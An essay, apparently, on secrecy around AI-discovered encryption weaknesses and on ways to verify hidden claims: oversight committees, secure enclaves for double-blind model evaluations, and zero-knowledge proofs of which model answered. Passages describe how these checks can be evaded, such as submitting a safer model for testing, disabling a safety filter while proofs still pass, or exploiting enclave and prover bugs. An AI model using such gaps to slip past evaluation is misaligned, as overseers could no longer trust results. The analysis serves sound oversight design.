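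Anthropic and OpenAI fairly cited her point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, but she also credits modern cryptography's strength to open inquiry and independent review, which the withheld findings have not had. Open review can also be much faster. Outside cryptographers read Anthropic's lattice papers and, within days, judged them interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Nobody outside a small circle can assess the secret weaknesses, or check the assurance that they don't affect the post-quantum standards.

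Publishing the lattice research was also much safer because, as Goldwasser explains, the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. Anthropic's decision to publish one discovery and withhold the other suggests that the withheld one is considerably more practical.

### The head start

The companies replied that they test their models' code-breaking abilities before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They added that other countries have laboratories too, so someone else might otherwise find the same weaknesses first and tell nobody.

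This is a good argument for looking for weaknesses. It seems to conflict with the report that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop, though the company may have wanted only to confine such work to a few people under tighter security. The argument also gives a good reason to withhold the mathematics, because an organisation can do everything on the NSA's list without it. It can record which algorithms it uses, modernise its certificates and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated.

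The argument doesn't explain why the companies withheld the algorithms' names. Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their own systems are most exposed and can replace those first, while a hospital has to guess or replace everything at once. Project Glasswing also gave chosen defenders a head start, but every user of the repaired software benefited. When a large company changes its own encryption, a hospital that hasn't switched is no safer.

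### How long such secrets last

Two other discoveries from autumn 2026 help show when secrecy is worth attempting. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). The announcement could still hurt someone with an old device. But standards bodies had told people years earlier to replace keys of that length, so keeping the weaknesses secret for longer would mostly have protected people who had ignored that advice.

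The other discovery was two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Researchers found them using OpenAI and Google models and reported them to PHP's developers, who released emergency repairs on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Coordinated disclosure was made for flaws like these, which were in one program with one group of maintainers, unlike a weakness in mathematics. Word still leaked before the repairs were ready. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK.

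A secret about PHP didn't last until a nearly finished repair was ready, so one about encryption is unlikely to last until 2030. Too many people need to hear at least part of it. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) described the rumours becoming more precise in the days before 5 December. A third laboratory with a similar model might also discover a weakness, since Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately and within months of each other. The two companies haven't said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, the secret may not last long after their competitors catch up.

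The mathematics of an attack may still stay secret longer than the name of the affected algorithm, because a name can easily spread by rumour, while the attack may take pages of argument that only a few people have read. PHP was harder to protect because anyone could study its source code, and a rumour about where to look might have been enough for an attacker with a good AI model.

### What could be public now

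The public can debate how long the secrecy should last without seeing the mathematics, but it needs to know who decides on release, by what date and under what review. None of the December statements included this information.

The companies said they consulted closely with the US government, but not who would prevail if they disagreed. The NSA would have a conflict of interest in settling such a dispute, because its codebreakers might benefit from delay. The agency has also subverted an American encryption standard so that it could easily decrypt supposedly secure messages, as Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 and Kostyuk and Landau (2022) recall in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had known about the new weaknesses for years and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified information could say.

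The US government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose flaws that its own agencies find. Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. A decade earlier, civil liberties groups had asked for individual reviews, regular public reports and short deadlines. Fortune (2016) reported that two former intelligence employees called these proposals a terrible idea, arguing that the existing process already put the United States at a disadvantage against its adversaries. That objection is much weaker here, because the government has already told its own operators to abandon the weakened methods.

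A review panel could include academic cryptographers and experts from allied countries. They would read the findings in confidence and publish a recommendation, but they shouldn't be able to veto cryptography research in general. According to int08h, the NSA sought a standing committee in the 1980s to review academics' manuscripts before publication. In the 1990s, export rules allowed the engineer Phil Karn to send Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* abroad but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk.

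The end date is harder to set. If the companies wait until the last old machine has switched, they will never publish. They could instead commit to publishing the mathematics once someone else publishes it or uses it in an attack, and otherwise by a fixed date such as the federal deadline of 2030. The panel could review the secrecy every six months and explain publicly why it should continue. It could also publish how many organisations know the secret and when each learned it, because anyone who knew before 2 December could have sold bitcoin at a much better price.

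The public may learn sooner anyway which algorithms are affected. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets American civilian encryption standards, said on 3 December that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. If the timetable retires P-256 much earlier than RSA, it will largely confirm what the specialists suspect, and withholding the reason will achieve little.

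## Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Outsiders have had to trust the companies' assurances about the encryption weaknesses. One remedy is to let a few people read a secret and report on it to the public. Engineers have also found ways to check certain claims without showing anyone the secret, by running a test inside a sealed computer or by publishing a mathematical proof.

### Legislators who read secrets

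Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it has nine members from the two houses of Parliament, none of whom can be ministers. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house appoints its own members. The members choose their own chair, hear most of their evidence in secret and can face prosecution if they leak it. The agencies must hand over what the committee asks for unless a minister refuses, for instance on grounds of national security. The committee can normally examine a particular operation only after it has ended.

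The committee publishes its reports, but the Prime Minister reads them first and can remove anything he thinks would harm the agencies' work. He must consult the committee, but he makes the final decision. Each report must state whether he removed anything, and the committee prints asterisks in place of the removed text.

The Prime Minister can also delay a report, because the Act sets no deadline for clearing it. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and he didn't clear it before the December election. Parliament then took until July 2020 to form a new committee, which published the report that month. The report was still useful, because readers could understand one of its criticisms without seeing secret intelligence. It revealed that the committee had received no assessment of whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European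 Union, and called for one.

The US Senate's intelligence committee has more formal power. It can vote to publish classified material, and if the President objects, it can ask the full Senate to decide.

A similar committee for AI could tell the public that a company had never run an important test, or had ignored the result. Britain's existing committee could ask GCHQ what it knows about the encryption weaknesses, but it has no power over companies, so it couldn't make Anthropic hand over the evidence that Byrne's committee asked to read in confidence. A new committee would also need a better rule on publication. The Prime Minister can cut criticism of agencies that answer to his own ministers, and an AI company with the same power could cut criticism of itself. A judge or regulator could instead decide what to cut, after hearing the company's objections.

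American surveillance law offers a model for what to publish. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on government requests to spy on people, but officials must review its significant opinions and release as much of them as practicable. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the published versions typically describe how the surveillance works, how agencies have broken the rules, and why the court considers it lawful or unlawful. The government removes some operational details. A report on a secret AI test could describe the test, the failures and the reasoning while leaving out the dangerous answers.

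### The double black box

Access to a secret decision doesn't help much if nobody can explain it. In the online journal Just Security, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes government use of AI for national security as a "double black box". Classification hides the decisions from outsiders, and the AI systems are often so opaque that neither their users nor their programmers can tell how they reached a recommendation. For example, the US Department of Defense uses AI to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and potential targets. A congressional committee could learn that the system had picked out a building, but the officials giving evidence might not know why.

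Deeks thinks Congress is poorly equipped for this work, because it has few staff, limited expertise and political distractions. Courts largely defer to the executive. She argues that secrecy can make even well-meaning officials careless and prone to groupthink, and that outsiders with different perspectives can correct them.

She suggests that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the one for covert action, or at least require regular reports. Congress could also create a joint committee on AI whose permanent staff would build technical knowledge. The staff could ask how often an opaque system's past recommendations had been wrong, and that error rate can be good evidence about the system even if nobody can explain its individual decisions.

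Deeks would also draw on allies and technology companies, which know some of the government's secrets and have leverage because the government needs their help. This works less well if the secret belongs to a company. A government that depends on a company's model may be reluctant to press it for evidence that the model is dangerous.

In principle, people with confidential access can judge anything, including whether a test was the right one and whether a risk is worth taking. Elected members even have some mandate to decide the latter. But people with this access can't show the evidence to an outside specialist who might spot a mistake, and citizens can't tell whether an investigation was careful or superficial. The other two methods work for far fewer questions, but they depend less on anyone's judgment.

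### A computer that neither side can look into

Suppose a government institute has a secret test and a company has a secret model. If the institute sends its questions to the company's computers, the company could read them and train a later model on them. If the company sends the model's weights to the institute, someone there could leak them.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted in memory, even from the owner of the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it can serve both sides:

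1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. Staff at the data centre see only scrambled data.
3. The chip calculates a hash, a short code, from all the software that the enclave has loaded, and signs it. The institute and the company each check that the hash matches the software they agreed to run.
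4. If it matches, the company uploads its weights and the institute uploads its questions, each through an encrypted connection.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends out only the agreed results and shuts down.

The hash is useful only if people know which software it stands for. Apart from the lowest layers, which belong to the chipmaker, the software therefore has to be public and built so that every build gives exactly the same result. Anyone can then rebuild it and calculate the hash. If somebody has substituted different software, a single honest person can expose it by publishing a different hash.

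The company may also want to hide part of the program that runs its model, but the hidden part could contain an instruction to copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose restricting the hidden part to operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of the approved operations can send data out of the enclave, so the institute doesn't need to know how the company has combined them.

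### From five rows of data to a real model

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations.

The test was tiny. It used GPT-2, whose weights had been public since 2019, in place of one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Each side also supplied a fake version of its material. A researcher used the fakes to write the evaluation program, which staff on both sides reviewed and approved. The enclave then received the real material, ran the program and returned the results to the researcher.

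The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the material, running the test and delivering the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The enclave slows a calculation by less than 5 percent, so computing power was not the main obstacle.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a sealed test and run it, but neither risked losing anything valuable. The researcher could also see GPT-2's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, which a company might want to hide for a newer model. GPT-2 fits easily on one chip, while the compressed weights of Kimi K3 would fill at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model, a problem that the pilot's organisers said researchers still had to address.

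In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave, this time with real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. One evaluator, the research institute AVERI, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Another, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

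The test ran on Google's own cloud, so the company that owned the model also ran the computers. Enclaves are designed to protect data from whoever runs the computers, so Google would have needed the chipmaker's help or a flaw in the system to read the questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) also proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves and likewise depends on trusting the hardware maker.

Enclave systems can have flaws. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited one for WhatsApp, it found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that might have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. One problem was that the system loaded some settings after the chip had calculated its hash. A malicious employee at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load harmful code, and users checking the hash would not have noticed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security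 from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how the problems were fixed.

If an enclave works properly, it can show that some set of weights earned a certain score on a certain test, but not that the questions were good. Because the questions are hidden from the company, its biologists can't point out mistakes in the answer key. The institute could ask an independent biologist to check the questions instead. If the enclave releases only total scores, the evaluator also can't notice a strange answer and ask a follow-up question.

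The evaluator also can't see which weights the company uploaded. The company could submit a safer version of its model than the one it sells. To rule that out, someone has to show that the tested model is the one customers use.

### Proving a calculation without showing the numbers

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove that a model with secret weights produced a particular reply. In simplified form, the type of proof that Anthropic uses works like this:

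1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights, calculated with hashes. It can't change the weights later without changing the fingerprint.
2. It runs the model and records the arithmetic.
3. It rewrites the record in a redundant form, so that one false step would spoil a large share of the entries. It also mixes in random numbers, so that a few entries reveal nothing about the weights.
4. It fixes this record with another fingerprint. A calculation on that fingerprint decides which entries the company must reveal, so it can't pick convenient ones.
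5. The customer's computer checks that the revealed entries are consistent with one another and with both fingerprints.

Suppose that any false claim spoils at least half the entries. If the customer checks 40 random ones, then:

chance of missing the fraud = (1/2)^40 ≈ 1 in a trillion

A cheat with a fast computer could keep trying until the check happened to select good entries, so real systems lower the odds that a false claim passes. The customer never sees the weights and does much less work than running the model would take.

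*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) introduced ZKAudit, a system that extends the idea to training. The developer publishes hashes of its training data and finished weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then sends a question in the form of a calculation, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it was calculated correctly. The auditor learns nothing else about the data or the weights, though the model's architecture must be public.

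For example, an auditor could ask how many training documents contained two or more terms from a blocklist of dangerous biology. An answer of zero would show that the developer had applied the filter, without revealing any documents, but it wouldn't show that the blocklist contained the right terms. ZKAudit also doesn't protect against poisoned data, which somebody has altered to make the model misbehave.

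The main obstacle was the computation that proofs required. ZKAudit handled image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than a modern chatbot. Proving even a single reply from a large language model was very slow. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

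### What FlashProve costs

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers from several other organisations. FlashProve proves that a model with a published fingerprint produced a given reply, but it doesn't deal with training. Its speed comes partly from the design of Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the work of proving grows with the number of parameters used for each token rather than the total.

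Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Make the proofs | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100 chip, working in batches |
| Send a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
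| Check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Total chip time for proving | 72 to 94 times as much as running the model |

Compared with 14.3 hours, this is an enormous improvement, but few companies would pay 72 times the normal cost for every reply. They could prove a random sample instead. If a regulator asked for proofs of one reply in 1,000, the extra cost would be:

72 × 0.001 = 7.2 percent

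Suppose the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 10,000 of a million replies. The chance that the sample would miss all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The regulator would have to choose the sample after the company had sent the replies, since otherwise the company could behave well only when it expected a check. FlashProve allows this because it can prove replies afterwards.

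*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for on-demand audits, where people want to rely on cryptography alone. It recommends sampling for a constant stream of requests, and enclaves where people trust the hardware.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help enforce rules on the pace of AI development by letting regulators check which models a company is running. Evaluators could also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. The *AViD Workshop 2026*, held in May, had already judged proofs of a model's version to be feasible and commercially useful.

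FlashProve isn't ready for most of this. It handles at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 800 words) per request, while an AI agent may work through many thousands. The proof also covers only the model, so a company could run the approved weights but switch off the separate filter that screens dangerous requests, and every proof would still pass.

Proofs are also of little use when people disagree about which calculation to do. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on which models it included. Nobody disputed the arithmetic, so although Anthropic could have proved that one set of choices gave a factor of 1.9, this would not have settled which models to include.

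A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence for a statement but not the statement itself. In spring 2026, Google's quantum researchers used one to show that they had an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic curve encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to prove their own discoveries in the same way, but a useful proof would have to state the information they are withholding, namely which algorithm they could attack and how many steps the attack took.

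### Trusting a different set of experts

One objection is that hardly anyone can check a chip's certificate or a cryptographic proof. People who didn't trust a company's safety team would instead have to trust chip designers and cryptographers, some of whom also work for AI companies. For example, Anthropic built FlashProve with help from its model Claude, and Google supplied the model and the computers for the 2026 enclave test.

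These experts also make mistakes. Two weeks after Google published its proof about the quantum circuit, Trail of Bits published one that appeared to beat it on every measure. The firm had exploited bugs in Google's proving program and had no better circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Google fixed the program and that Google's scientific claims still stood. Anthropic took more precautions with FlashProve and wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security guarantees. But it doesn't promise that its paper, those formal proofs and the running program match exactly, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

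Defenders can reply that outsiders are more likely to catch these experts' mistakes. Trail of Bits found Google's bugs within two weeks, whereas nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence about Anthropic's research.

| Method | Whom the public has to trust | How a failure could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential access | The people who read the secret, and whoever clears their report | A member dissents, or somebody later publishes the evidence |
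| Secure enclave | The chipmaker, and people who have reviewed the software | Anyone rebuilds the software and gets a different hash, or researchers find a flaw in the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The designers of the proof system and the checking program | Anyone studies the published method and finds a bug |

Citizens can't do these checks themselves, but they can choose which expert to believe, including one who dislikes the company. Common standards would also help, because experts could check every company's system against the same requirements. NIST, the American standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use private data, and intends to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

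I find no such reply to a related worry, that technical certainty about a small claim will make a larger one seem proven.

A company could advertise a cryptographically proven score on a weak test, and many readers would take it as proof that the model was safe. Combining the methods would reduce this danger. A committee's experts could read the secret questions and publish their opinion of them, an enclave could run the test, and proofs on a sample of replies could show that customers were using the weights that were tested. The committee would still have to explain why it considered a score acceptable, and voters could judge that explanation without seeing the questions.
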